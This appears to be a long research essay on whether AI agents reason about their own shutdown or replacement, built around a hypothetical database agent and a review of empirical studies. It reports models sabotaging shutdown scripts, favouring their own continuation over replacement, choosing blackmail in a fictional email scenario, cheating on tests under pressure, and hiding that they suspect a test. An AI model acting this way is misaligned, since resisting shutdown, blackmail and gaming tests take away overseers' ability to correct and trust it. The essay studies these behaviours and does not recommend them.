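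Researchers could train a copy of the database agent to predict whether it would still ask for a delay without the 17:00 notice. They would need to check a sample of its predictions by removing the notice. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of check when the stakes are high. Even a perfect prediction would show only that the notice mattered, which it would whether the agent relied on a schema, a habit or a plan.

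### From reporting a state to reasoning about stopping

Suppose a future version of the agent could correctly report every active concept. While reading the notice, it might say that it was representing "shutdown". When Anthropic's researchers injected a "shutdown" vector into Opus 4.1, the model claimed to be having an emotional response. The researchers say their experiment wasn't designed to test such claims.

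The concept of shutting down needn't refer to the agent. It could refer to the old server or the copying tool, either of which might shut down after the migration. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* leaves open how far models tie their internal states to the assistant they are playing rather than to the user or anyone else in the text. In Gemma, detection was most reliable in the usual assistant format, and the model made more false reports when it had to write a story about an AI describing its state. This result shows which format works best for reporting, but it doesn't establish what the reports are about.

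If the notice says that "agent-7" will be replaced, the network has to identify agent-7 as the agent whose messages it is writing before it can represent itself as the thing that may stop running. It could do this by reading its instructions, and an operator with the same log could make the same identification. Injection experiments test for information that isn't in the text, so a model's performance on them doesn't show whether it makes this connection.

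An agent that makes the connection may still not reason from it. Reasoning from the fact that it will stop would require outcome planning, but the agent might write "my replacement" in its message and ask for more time only because training had rewarded such requests. The Anthropic experiments mostly injected single words, and the researchers list whole propositions and preferences among the things still to try. "I will stop before the copy is finished" is a whole proposition about the agent, the job and the order of two events, so it is more complex than a single word like "shutdown".

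## Reasoning about shutdown and replacement

An agent that reasons from the fact that it will stop running has to connect that fact to a goal. Researchers have told models that they will stop running, in a log message or an email, and recorded what the models did next. Most of these experiments measure only behaviour, and several explanations fit the results. In two studies, researchers also changed the model's activations, which gives better evidence about causes.

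### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, asked models to solve simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, but three OpenAI models sometimes disabled the script anyway. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs even when the prompt told it to accept being shut down before finishing the task.

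These models went much further than the database agent, which only asks its operator for more time. But in both cases, an interruption would leave a task unfinished.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to find out why the models resist shutdown. They built a similar environment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to keep requesting problems until it received the message "Done", then submit all its answers. The third request produced a warning that the next one would trigger a shutdown, so a model that complied would never submit anything. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately, so even a quick look at the shutdown script counted as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times.

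| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same priority, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No instruction about priority, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The instructions that gave shutdown priority also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Palisade had tried to clarify its own instructions with less success. When Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording in its environment, the wording was again less effective, so small differences in a prompt can matter a lot.

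### The same decision from both sides

A model in the middle of a task has a reason to keep running even if it doesn't value its own existence, because being shut down would prevent it from finishing. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) removed this reason by testing models without an unfinished task. They asked models whether a company should replace a deployed software system with a candidate that had a higher average score on standard tests. Each model made the decision twice with the same scores, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate.

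If $\phi_i(r)$ is the model's decision on scenario $i$ in role $r$, its *self-preservation rate* is

$$\mathrm{SPR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\phi_i(\text{deployed}) = \text{keep} \ \text{ and } \ \phi_i(\text{candidate}) = \text{replace}\}.$$

The expression in the sum is 1 when the model keeps the old system when assigned the role of incumbent but replaces it when assigned the role of candidate. A cautious model that keeps the old system in both roles scores 0, as does one that always upgrades. The role swap therefore isolates the effect of telling a model which system it is. A plain shutdown scenario mixes that effect with caution about change and a tendency to finish the task.

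An operator could do something similar with the database agent by telling it that it is the newer agent, due to take over at 17:00, and asking whether the handover should wait. The copy will be incomplete either way, so an agent concerned only with the copy should recommend a delay whichever role it is given. If it recommends a delay only when it is the incumbent, the incomplete copy can't be the whole reason.

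Migliarini and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios, and 13 of the models had reversal rates above 40%. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast scored 77.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 61.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%. Reversals were most common when the candidate was less than two percentage points better. Models often objected as incumbents that switching would bring costs or risks the scenario hadn't mentioned, but dismissed those costs as candidates.

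A low rate doesn't necessarily mean good judgement. In another experiment, models judged replacements under their own names, using published test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any challenger, including some that scored lower. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that its low rate may come from too much deference.

A high rate doesn't show that a model values continuing to run, either. A model might argue for whichever product it is told it is, much as a debater argues for an assigned side. Migliarini and colleagues added a neutral role in which the model compared two other systems. Decisions made in the candidate role generally matched the neutral ones. In the models with the highest rates, decisions made in the deployed role often did not, so most of the inconsistency came from that role. This is imperfect evidence about the role's effect, because the neutral version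 also had no system prompt. An incumbent defending its position is also a familiar schema. The researchers accept that they measured choices and not the motives behind them.

### Stories about machines and rivals

Imitation is a plausible source for some of this behaviour. In one version of its experiment, Palisade told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after the shutdown. Resistance rose substantially in every model it tested with this warning. A concern with finishing the maths problems can't easily explain the increase, because the warning doesn't change how a shutdown would affect that work. Imitation could explain it, since in fiction about AI a last copy is often worth fighting for. A model that valued its own survival would respond the same way, though, and Palisade thought the models probably recognised the situation as fictional.

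The role-swap results also depend on how the prompt says the two systems are related. For the standard version of Qwen3-30B, calling the successor a competitor raised the rate from 76.6% to 81.4%, while calling it a fine-tuned version of the old model lowered it to 67.9%. Stories of rivalry and succession could account for both changes. For the version trained to reason at length, the fine-tuning description lowered the rate more, from 33.2% to 16.7%, but the original rate had a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs, so chance may explain much of the drop.

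Models sometimes also act to keep other models running. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study of this behaviour, which the researchers call *peer preservation*. They suggest that models could be reproducing human patterns of protecting loved ones, or even strangers, and they also consider a general aversion to harming other agents. Either explanation would cover cases where the other model's survival doesn't help with the task.

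Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make a much broader case for imitation in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. They argue that transformers relate words only to other words, so a model that appears to reason about causes is recycling traces of human reasoning. They apply this argument to what they call simulated "self-preservation", which they report seeing in twelve models under extended prompts. But an argument about all transformers can't explain why some models resist shutdown and others accept it. The claim that models only recycle text also doesn't account for the chess and Dallas experiments, which found intermediate steps that affect a network's output.

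### Finishing the task

A reinforced habit of clearing obstacles, including the shutdown script, fits Palisade's original experiment better. The models that kept disabling the script after Palisade told them not to were all OpenAI models trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems. When Palisade asked models to explain their actions, their answers often cited the need to complete the task. Palisade's researchers now agree that something like a drive to finish tasks explains much of the behaviour.

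The same habit can't explain the role-swap results, because those scenarios contain no unfinished task. More reasoning also tended to reduce the bias. The open model gpt-oss-20b had a rate of 69.8% at low reasoning effort and 37.9% at high. If a habit is involved in the role swap, it is more likely a habit of defending an assigned role. The two results probably have different causes, although people often describe both as self-preservation.

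### Which instruction comes first

Rajamanoharan and Nanda think conflicting instructions explain the resistance in Palisade's environment. The user has asked the model both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from submitting its answers. Gemini's written reasoning often included ways to finish the task or save its progress. Speculation about whether the warning was part of the real challenge appeared in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an instruction about shutdown, and in 89% of the smaller number of non-compliant runs where the prompt had told the model to comply.

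A model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its decision, but the researchers also changed the instructions, and resistance to shutdown disappeared. Resistance stayed at zero even when the model learned that it would be wiped and replaced. The researchers conclude that the environment gives little evidence of a survival drive, although both their results and Palisade's are consistent with a mild preference for staying on. They also warn that resistance could return in a modified environment.

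The database agent's operator could try the same thing by telling the agent that the 17:00 replacement takes priority over finishing the copy. If the agent then stopped asking for a delay, unclear priorities would be part of the explanation for why it had asked. But the operator still wouldn't know how the agent had connected the replacement to the copy.

### Running as a means

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the results are compatible with *instrumental reasoning*, in which a model avoids shutdown because running helps it achieve a goal. On this view, the model recognises that a shutdown would stop it from finishing but gives more weight to a clear order, so its obedience wouldn't show that the reasoning was absent.

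One of the investigators replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the *narrow* kind, a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the task the model has just been given. In the *general* kind, reinforcement learning has produced a model that tries to preserve itself whenever it can, even if instructions can override this. The investigator thinks narrow instrumental reasoning and instruction following can explain everything in the experiment, so the experiment adds no evidence for the general kind.

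The commenter doesn't find the distinction reassuring, because a model that works out from scratch, for each new task, that it should keep running would be dangerous in much the same way as one with a lasting drive. The commenter and the investigator disagree partly because they differ on how well people can control a model's goals. The investigator considers the problem much more manageable if a sentence in the prompt can reliably make the model put obeying a shutdown above every task. The commenter expects such patches to fail as developers train models on longer tasks, because many other harmful actions can also help with a goal and nobody can list them all in advance.

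Narrow instrumental reasoning is outcome planning in which the model treats continuing to run as a means to an end. This fits the last row of the table well, since a model that has submitted its answers no longer needs to keep running. But a habit of resisting shutdown triggered by an unfinished task would stop at the same point, because the experiment removed the most likely cue for the habit along with the reason for resisting.

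Instrumental reasoning explains the role-swap results less well. The incumbent has no task that depends on its continued operation, and a model trying to benefit the company should make the same choice in both roles. A planner would reverse its choice only if its goal included its own installation or continued use.

### Desperation and blackmail

The best-known internal evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that represent emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character experiencing that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally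 neutral text, to reduce the influence of features unrelated to emotion.

The resulting directions respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken a dose of Tylenol, and only the number of milligrams changed between prompts. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active. The directions track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text, regardless of whose emotion it is. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that persistent activity in the network records the assistant's own emotional state, and they stress that their results don't show that the model feels anything.

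Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a scenario in which the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from the emails that another AI system would soon replace Alex and that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The "desperate" direction first became active while the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It became active again as the model wrote its response, and spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. The activity returned to its usual level when the model went back to ordinary emails.

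The researchers then steered the model along these directions to test whether they affected its choice. Without steering, it chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" direction raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. A Russian-language news report, The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила «эмоциональные векторы» в Claude и научилась управлять ими*, gives the rate with "desperate" as 72%. These runs all used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released, and the released model rarely chooses blackmail in such scenarios.

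Even without steering, the "desperate" direction was active as the model chose blackmail, so the steering probably didn't just activate a dormant pathway.

The "desperate" direction isn't specific to shutdown. It also became active when the model detected that it was using up its token budget in a coding session. Steering with it made the model more likely to cheat on programming tests that it couldn't pass honestly, even though those tasks involved no threat of replacement. In some of those runs, the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical while the steering pushed the model towards cheating. The direction therefore seems to represent being under pressure, which doesn't require a goal of staying switched on.

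The experiments with "anger" are also hard to explain through a goal of survival. Moderate steering made blackmail more common, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company. The disclosure was still hostile, but it destroyed the model's leverage over the executive. An emotion direction can therefore change what a model does without making the action serve its original purpose.

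A schema could explain the main result. Sofroniew and colleagues think models learn about emotions because desperate people in human writing act differently from calm ones, and they found the directions using stories. Outcome planning could also explain it. In its formula, "desperate" might raise the value $V(o)$ that the model gives to outcomes in which it avoids replacement, and the model could then choose blackmail because of its predicted effect. Or "desperate" might make blackmail more likely without the model predicting what blackmail would achieve. The steering results can't show which of these happens.

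### Changing a small model's choice

Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, intervened more directly on choices about shutdown. The 0.8-billion-parameter model chose between two answers, labelled A and B. In the shutdown scenarios, one answer kept a process running and the other accepted its shutdown. Half of these scenarios concerned the model itself and half another process. Davaripour presented each scenario twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

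To find a steering direction, he calculated how small changes to the activations $h$ at one layer would affect the difference between the scores for the two answers:

$$g = \nabla_h\,(z_{\text{keep}} - z_{\text{stop}}).$$

He averaged this over 24 training scenarios and scaled the result to length one to get a direction $v$. Steering against $v$ should make the model more likely to accept the shutdown.

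A separate classifier first checked whether a prompt was about shutdown. If it was, and the model preferred to keep the process running, the procedure tried five steering strengths, from 1% to 20% of the length of $h$. It used the smallest one that reversed the preference while keeping most of the probability on A and B.

Across the validation and held-out scenarios, the procedure changed only 4 of the 123 responses eligible for steering. In all four cases, the model had already accepted the shutdown when the same answers appeared in the opposite order, so the steering mainly corrected an inconsistency caused by the order. It did not change any decisions in the control tasks unrelated to shutdown.

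All four changes involved the model's own shutdown, but this is only a weak hint that the direction has something to do with the self. If four changes were spread at random over the 123 eligible responses, all four would fall among those about the model's own shutdown about 3% of the time. The responses are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because the answer orders were paired.

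The unsteered answers are more informative. Among the shutdown scenarios that the classifier detected, the model preferred to keep itself running in 53 of 106 responses and another process running in 70 of 106. A general preference for leaving processes on would explain this difference better than a goal of self-preservation. Davaripour likewise says that choosing to keep running doesn't show that the model has such an objective, motive or intention.

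### Suspecting a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects the threat isn't real. Adding "This is an evaluation" to the role-swap prompt lowered the rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B from 33.2% to 19.7%, though this change too was smaller than the standard deviation between its earlier runs. The standard version's rate rose slightly.

Suspicion of this kind doesn't always appear in a model's text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool that translates activations into sentences and used it in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Some translations indicated that the model believed it was being tested when it hadn't said so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

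This makes both acceptance and resistance harder to interpret in a shutdown experiment. A model that thinks it is in a test might accept shutdown because it expects that to be the right answer, or resist because it takes the shutdown to be a puzzle, as Gemini's reasoning sometimes suggested. If the database agent represented the 17:00 notice as part of a test, its request might be weak evidence of how it would respond to a real replacement.

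### Between the notice and the action

The steering studies identify things that can change a model's behaviour when it faces shutdown. Steering a model toward "desperate" makes blackmail more likely, and steering along a direction calculated from the answers can occasionally reverse a choice. Neither result traces the steps by which a model might go from having a goal, to predicting that it will stop running, to choosing an action to prevent that.

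For Alex, the last of those steps would be blackmail, chosen because the model predicted it would stop the replacement. Activity along the "desperate" direction follows the story closely, but it could rise either because the model has worked out that blackmail would stop the replacement or because the emails resemble a thriller.

None of these studies includes an attribution graph of that path, and a published one may not exist. The Jacobian lens showed that a model can represent a threat of shutdown before it writes anything, and steering showed that emotion directions can influence how a model responds to such a threat. These results support separate links in the path but don't connect them.

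## What would make such reasoning new

When a model argues against being shut down, people often ask whether it came up with the argument on its own. It may have put an old argument in new words, or combined familiar steps in a way that nobody has written down before. The answer also depends on what the model's training data contained, which nobody can learn from the argument alone.

### Grades of novelty

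Almost any long message is new in the weak sense that no training document contains exactly the same string. The table lists this grade of novelty first, then stronger ones.

| Grade | What the training data lacks | Example from the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| New string | The exact words | A memorised plea for time with a different server name |
| Known schema, new facts | These particular details | A familiar kind of request for an extension, with this copy's two clock times |
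| New combination of known steps | This way of joining the steps | The agent infers from a budget file that it will stop at 17:00, and schedules a job on the old server to finish the copy without it |
| New schema | The general pattern of argument | An argument about stopping that no training text makes, and that would also work for other agents and jobs |

The request for a delay probably belongs in the second row, because people often ask for extensions in much the same way. An example of the last row is harder to find. The argument that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is dead must have been a new schema once, but it is probably in the training data of any model trained on recent writing about AI.

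An argument's grade of novelty depends on how finely we describe it. The schema "remove whatever stands between you and the goal" is coarse enough to fit every plan, while a sufficiently detailed description makes every log unique. Researchers testing for a new schema therefore have to decide what would count as the same schema before they look at the training data.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, published in Interalia Magazine, the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes *historical* creativity, which produces ideas new in history, from *psychological* creativity, which produces ideas new to the person who has them. For both, she requires the idea to be surprising and valuable as well as new. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is new to the girl, though Shakespeare had it first. Boden would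 give her less credit if someone had put the key ideas into the conversation beforehand.

A language model's training data corresponds to what the girl had read, and its prompt corresponds to the conversation. If the operator's notice ends with "reply here to request a delay", the agent's request isn't new even if no training document contains anything like it. Whether an output is new therefore depends on the model's training data and prompt, so two models could write the same request word for word and it could be new for only one of them.

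In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) also distinguishes three forms of creativity and argues that AI can model all of them. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas, *exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style or set of rules, and *transformational* creativity changes the rules. These forms correspond roughly to the last three grades, and exploratory creativity is closest to applying a known schema to new facts.

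### Searching the training data

The most direct way to trace an output's origins is to search the training data for it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) takes a response from OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and highlights the passages that appear word for word in its trillions of training tokens. It searches in real time and shows the source documents. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models because the developers don't publish the data.

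Other researchers turn such matches into a score. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) checks which short word sequences in a model's output occur in its training data. Since gibberish would score very well on originality alone, the paper combines originality $o$ with a quality rating $q$ from another language model:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2oq}{o+q}.$$

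An output with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores only 0.18.

Exact matching misses paraphrases. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) searched for training passages with a similar meaning, compared them with the output at several lengths, and calibrated the scores against human writing. They found that the SmolLM models draw on much longer stretches of training data than earlier work had reported, and that instruction tuning made the outputs more novel.

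A search could find an old log that closely resembles the database agent's message, but the model might have produced the same message without that log. If the search finds nothing similar, the model may still have learned the schema from thousands of documents that share no sentence with the message.

### Estimating a document's influence

*Influence functions* estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had more weight in training. Let $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ be the prediction error on document $z$ of a network with parameters $\theta$. Giving document $z_m$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the best parameters to

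$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta).$$

If $f(\theta)$ is the log-probability of the output we want to explain, such as the agent's request, the influence of $z_m$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $\epsilon$ moves away from zero:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^*).$$

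$H$ is the curvature matrix of the training error. Adding one more copy of the document corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$.

Suppose a network has a single parameter and the curvature is 4. Raising the parameter increases $f$ at a rate of 2 and reduces the error on the document at a rate of 3. The influence is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. More weight on the document would raise the parameter, which would make the request more likely.

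The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique best set of parameters, which never happens with a large language model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore replace $H$ with a better-behaved approximation, $G + \lambda I$. The result estimates how the finished network would adjust to the document while staying close to its current parameters and its current outputs on other text. They warn that this probably misses effects such as the formation of a complex circuit during training.

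### A wish not to be shut down

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, a user tells an AI assistant that the experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it would prefer to continue existing and learning.

For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings with this exchange but had little to do with its meaning. One was about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing".

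For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer named Hal asks the departing crew why they can't stay. Another described a man close to death in the desert. Neither shares much wording with the assistant's reply, but both concern someone who may be about to die or be left alone. The larger model's connection to its training data was therefore much more abstract, and the desert passage wasn't about a machine.

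In another example, the assistant said its goal was to become superintelligent and ensure its own survival. One passage that influenced this reply explained that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its own off switch. So even a reply that gives the instrumental argument for staying on may draw on a text that spells it out.

The researchers also checked whether the method could detect plain copying. For six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address, the top results always contained the exact words. They found no clear case of copying in the assistant's ordinary replies, where influence was spread across many documents.

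They conclude that the assistant was imitating its training data at a high level of abstraction. They found no influential passages about complex plans, which they would have expected if the refusal had come from planning. They call this only weak evidence against planning, because a general ability to plan might come from so many documents that none stands out. The method also has difficulty with newly formed circuits, which weakens the evidence further because a planning ability may well depend on one.

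The example also gave the model little to plan for. The assistant had no unfinished task and no tools, so a familiar speech was the obvious way to continue. The database agent has a job that the replacement would interrupt, so we can't infer from the 2023 result whether its request has the same source.

The researchers also computed influence on the pretrained model, although the refusal came from a fine-tuned assistant, so they couldn't detect anything that fine-tuning had taught the assistant. They searched only part of the training data and considered only the MLP layers.

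### Procedures shared by many documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of estimate to compare reasoning with factual recall. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 questions about arithmetic, slopes or linear equations. The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

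| Questions | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain answers to individual steps, but the researchers found them outside the 500 most influential documents. The influential documents more often showed how to do the calculation. For the larger model, every slope question had a document among its top 100 that explained the method in code or mathematics.

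A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed. This didn't happen for most factual questions, or for most control questions that looked like the reasoning problems but needed no reasoning. The models therefore seem to have learned a procedure from many documents and applied it to new numbers.

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation, that the documents most important for reasoning may have been too rare to appear in their sample of 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data. They consider this unlikely for multiplication and subtraction with small numbers, which are common.

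*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in which models trained first on structured data with no real-world meaning, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The first stage improved what the models learned in the second. A model might therefore acquire part of a reasoning procedure from text unrelated to the subject it later reasons about.

Researchers could apply Ruis and colleagues' approach to the database agent by computing influences for many logs that show different clock times. If the agent were reproducing a stored log, one document should have the most influence when the log's wording is close to it. If the agent had learned to compare a finishing time with a deadline, the same broad set of documents should matter for every pair of times. That would put the request in the second grade, or the third if the agent combined the comparison with other steps in a new way.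 But a schema for asking for extensions could produce the same pattern.

### How far to trust the estimates

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence estimates in a case where they knew which examples had caused a behaviour. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. The model then complied with 90% of harmful requests, compared with under 1% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible.

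The best of three influence methods identified a harmful example as the most influential only 7.3% of the time. A much simpler method, which looks for training examples whose activations resemble those for the output, did so 97.7% of the time. On an even mix of harmful and harmless examples, the influence methods' rates rose to between 92.5% and 95%. Li and colleagues blame the poor results on approximation errors, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence, because a large change in parameters need not change what a model does.

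They didn't test the more accurate approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, and they studied fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Ruis and colleagues also have some direct support for their approximation. When they removed the documents it ranked highest from a fine-tuning set and retrained the model, accuracy dropped significantly more than after removing random documents.

Even so, it is easy to read too much into a list of influential passages, especially if they make a good story. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For example, someone who wanted to show that the database agent had copied its request could report only the method that found the closest match.

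### Changing the training data

A better test is to train the model again on different data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model had ordinary web text, and another had the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including stories about evil machines. Two more had ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well.

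The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action would typically help an AI preserve itself, avoid shutdown or gain resources. Some scenarios came from articles and others from textbooks, and the researchers had written synthetic documents only about the ones from articles.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
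|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI affected the models' choices. The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios that the synthetic documents didn't cover. This supports Marks and colleagues' proposal to give AI better role models. The bad examples made little difference, and none on the textbook scenarios, perhaps because ordinary text already contains plenty of them.

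Some of the effect survived further training as an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the one trained on ordinary text did so 34% of the time. Even the model trained with bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to correct.

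The filtered model still chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, but this doesn't show that it worked out those choices for itself. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, and these small models only had to pick an option, without building an argument. The filter also left in most stories about people trying to survive, so a passage like the one about the man in the desert would pass through it. Grosse and colleagues' results suggest that such passages can influence what an AI says about its own shutdown.

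The experiment also provides little evidence about agents. The models answered single questions without tools, and their later training did not include the reinforcement learning that might produce a habit of finishing tasks. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips, so researchers can't do a new run for every document that might matter.

Fine-tuning takes less compute, but it raises the question of which training data the reasoning must be absent from to count as new. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on text containing claims of consciousness went on to express sadness about shutdown and a desire for lasting memory, neither of which appeared explicitly in that text. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models. These statements were new relative to the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data probably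 contained many stories in which a conscious machine says such things.

### Why novelty entered the debate on consciousness

The same worry about copying arises when a model says it has feelings. Human writing is full of descriptions of experience, so a model could learn to produce them without experiencing anything. In Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner propose to deal with this by "boxing in" an AI before testing it. The developers would deny it internet access and any knowledge of the world, especially of neuroscience and conscious experience. They would need to keep it isolated only until the test was over.

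The examiners would then ask questions that should be easier for a being with experiences to understand. In *Artificial You*, Schneider gives the example of reincarnation, because even people who don't believe in it can vaguely grasp the idea of their mind returning. In the most demanding version, the AI would have to come up with ideas about consciousness unprompted. In Boden's terms, those ideas would be new to the AI, although people have had them for thousands of years.

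A language model is a poor candidate for this test because it needs a vast amount of human text to learn language. Developers could remove every document that mentions consciousness, but novels that describe grief without using that word would stay in the data. Tice and colleagues' filter targeted only text about AI and sinister non-human characters, and it flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. Removing every trace of experience might leave too little to train on, and critics could still say that the model had picked up the idea from whatever remained.

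In Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, the philosophers David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel raise a different objection. People who readily attribute consciousness to sophisticated machines don't need the test. Those sceptical enough to want it usually think a machine could behave in all the right ways without experiencing anything, so they shouldn't be convinced when a machine passes. That leaves few people whose doubts the test could settle. Udell and Schwitzgebel still welcome the attempt and hope for a similar test that more people could accept.

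Some theories of consciousness don't require novelty. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) argue that a machine would be conscious if it could monitor itself and make information available for flexible use throughout the system. Novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a thought to meet these conditions. They see close parallels between the J-space and the workspace in human brains, but they urge caution because Claude has no body or lasting memory of events, and its sense of self differs from a person's.

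Others deny that the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* lists prominent theorists who think conscious AI is very distant, if it is possible at all. It also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25% of whom expected conscious AI within ten years. Tracing where an agent's argument came from won't resolve that disagreement.

Experience doesn't require novelty or planning. Someone who stubs a toe and swears out of habit is in pain, although the word is neither new nor planned. As far as anyone knows, novelty and planning can each also occur without experience. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied looks several moves ahead, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that it feels something when it loses.

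## Why a traced computation cannot by itself show that reasoning is new

An attribution graph of the database agent contains features, edges and error nodes, but no training documents. If an argument is new because of what the model's training data lacked, even a perfect graph would leave out the deciding fact. The argument for this goes as follows:

1. A traced computation describes how a network with fixed weights turns a particular prompt into a particular output.
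2. Whether the reasoning in that output is new depends on how the weights came to be, and above all on what the training data contained.
3. Two networks with different training histories could carry out the same traced computation, with the reasoning new for only one of them.
4. So the traced computation alone doesn't settle whether the reasoning is new.

If the traced computation $G$ determined the novelty $N$ of the reasoning, any two networks with the same $G$ would also have the same $N$. A single pair of networks with $G_A = G_B$ but $N_A \neq N_B$ therefore shows that $G$ does not determine $N$.

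### Two agents with the same graph

Take the version of the database case in which only a line in a budget file implies that the agent will stop at 17:00, an hour before the copy is due to finish. Two agents, one running on model A and the other on model B, read the same log. Both write a command that schedules a job on the old server to finish the copy without them. Researchers trace the command in each model and find the same steps:

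- the budget line activates a feature for running out of computing time at 17:00;
- that feature and the 18:00 finishing time activate a feature for an unfinished copy;
- the unfinished copy and the goal of a complete one activate a feature for handing work to something that will still be running, which promotes the scheduling command.

Interventions support every step in both models. If researchers swap 17:00 for 19:00, neither agent schedules the job.

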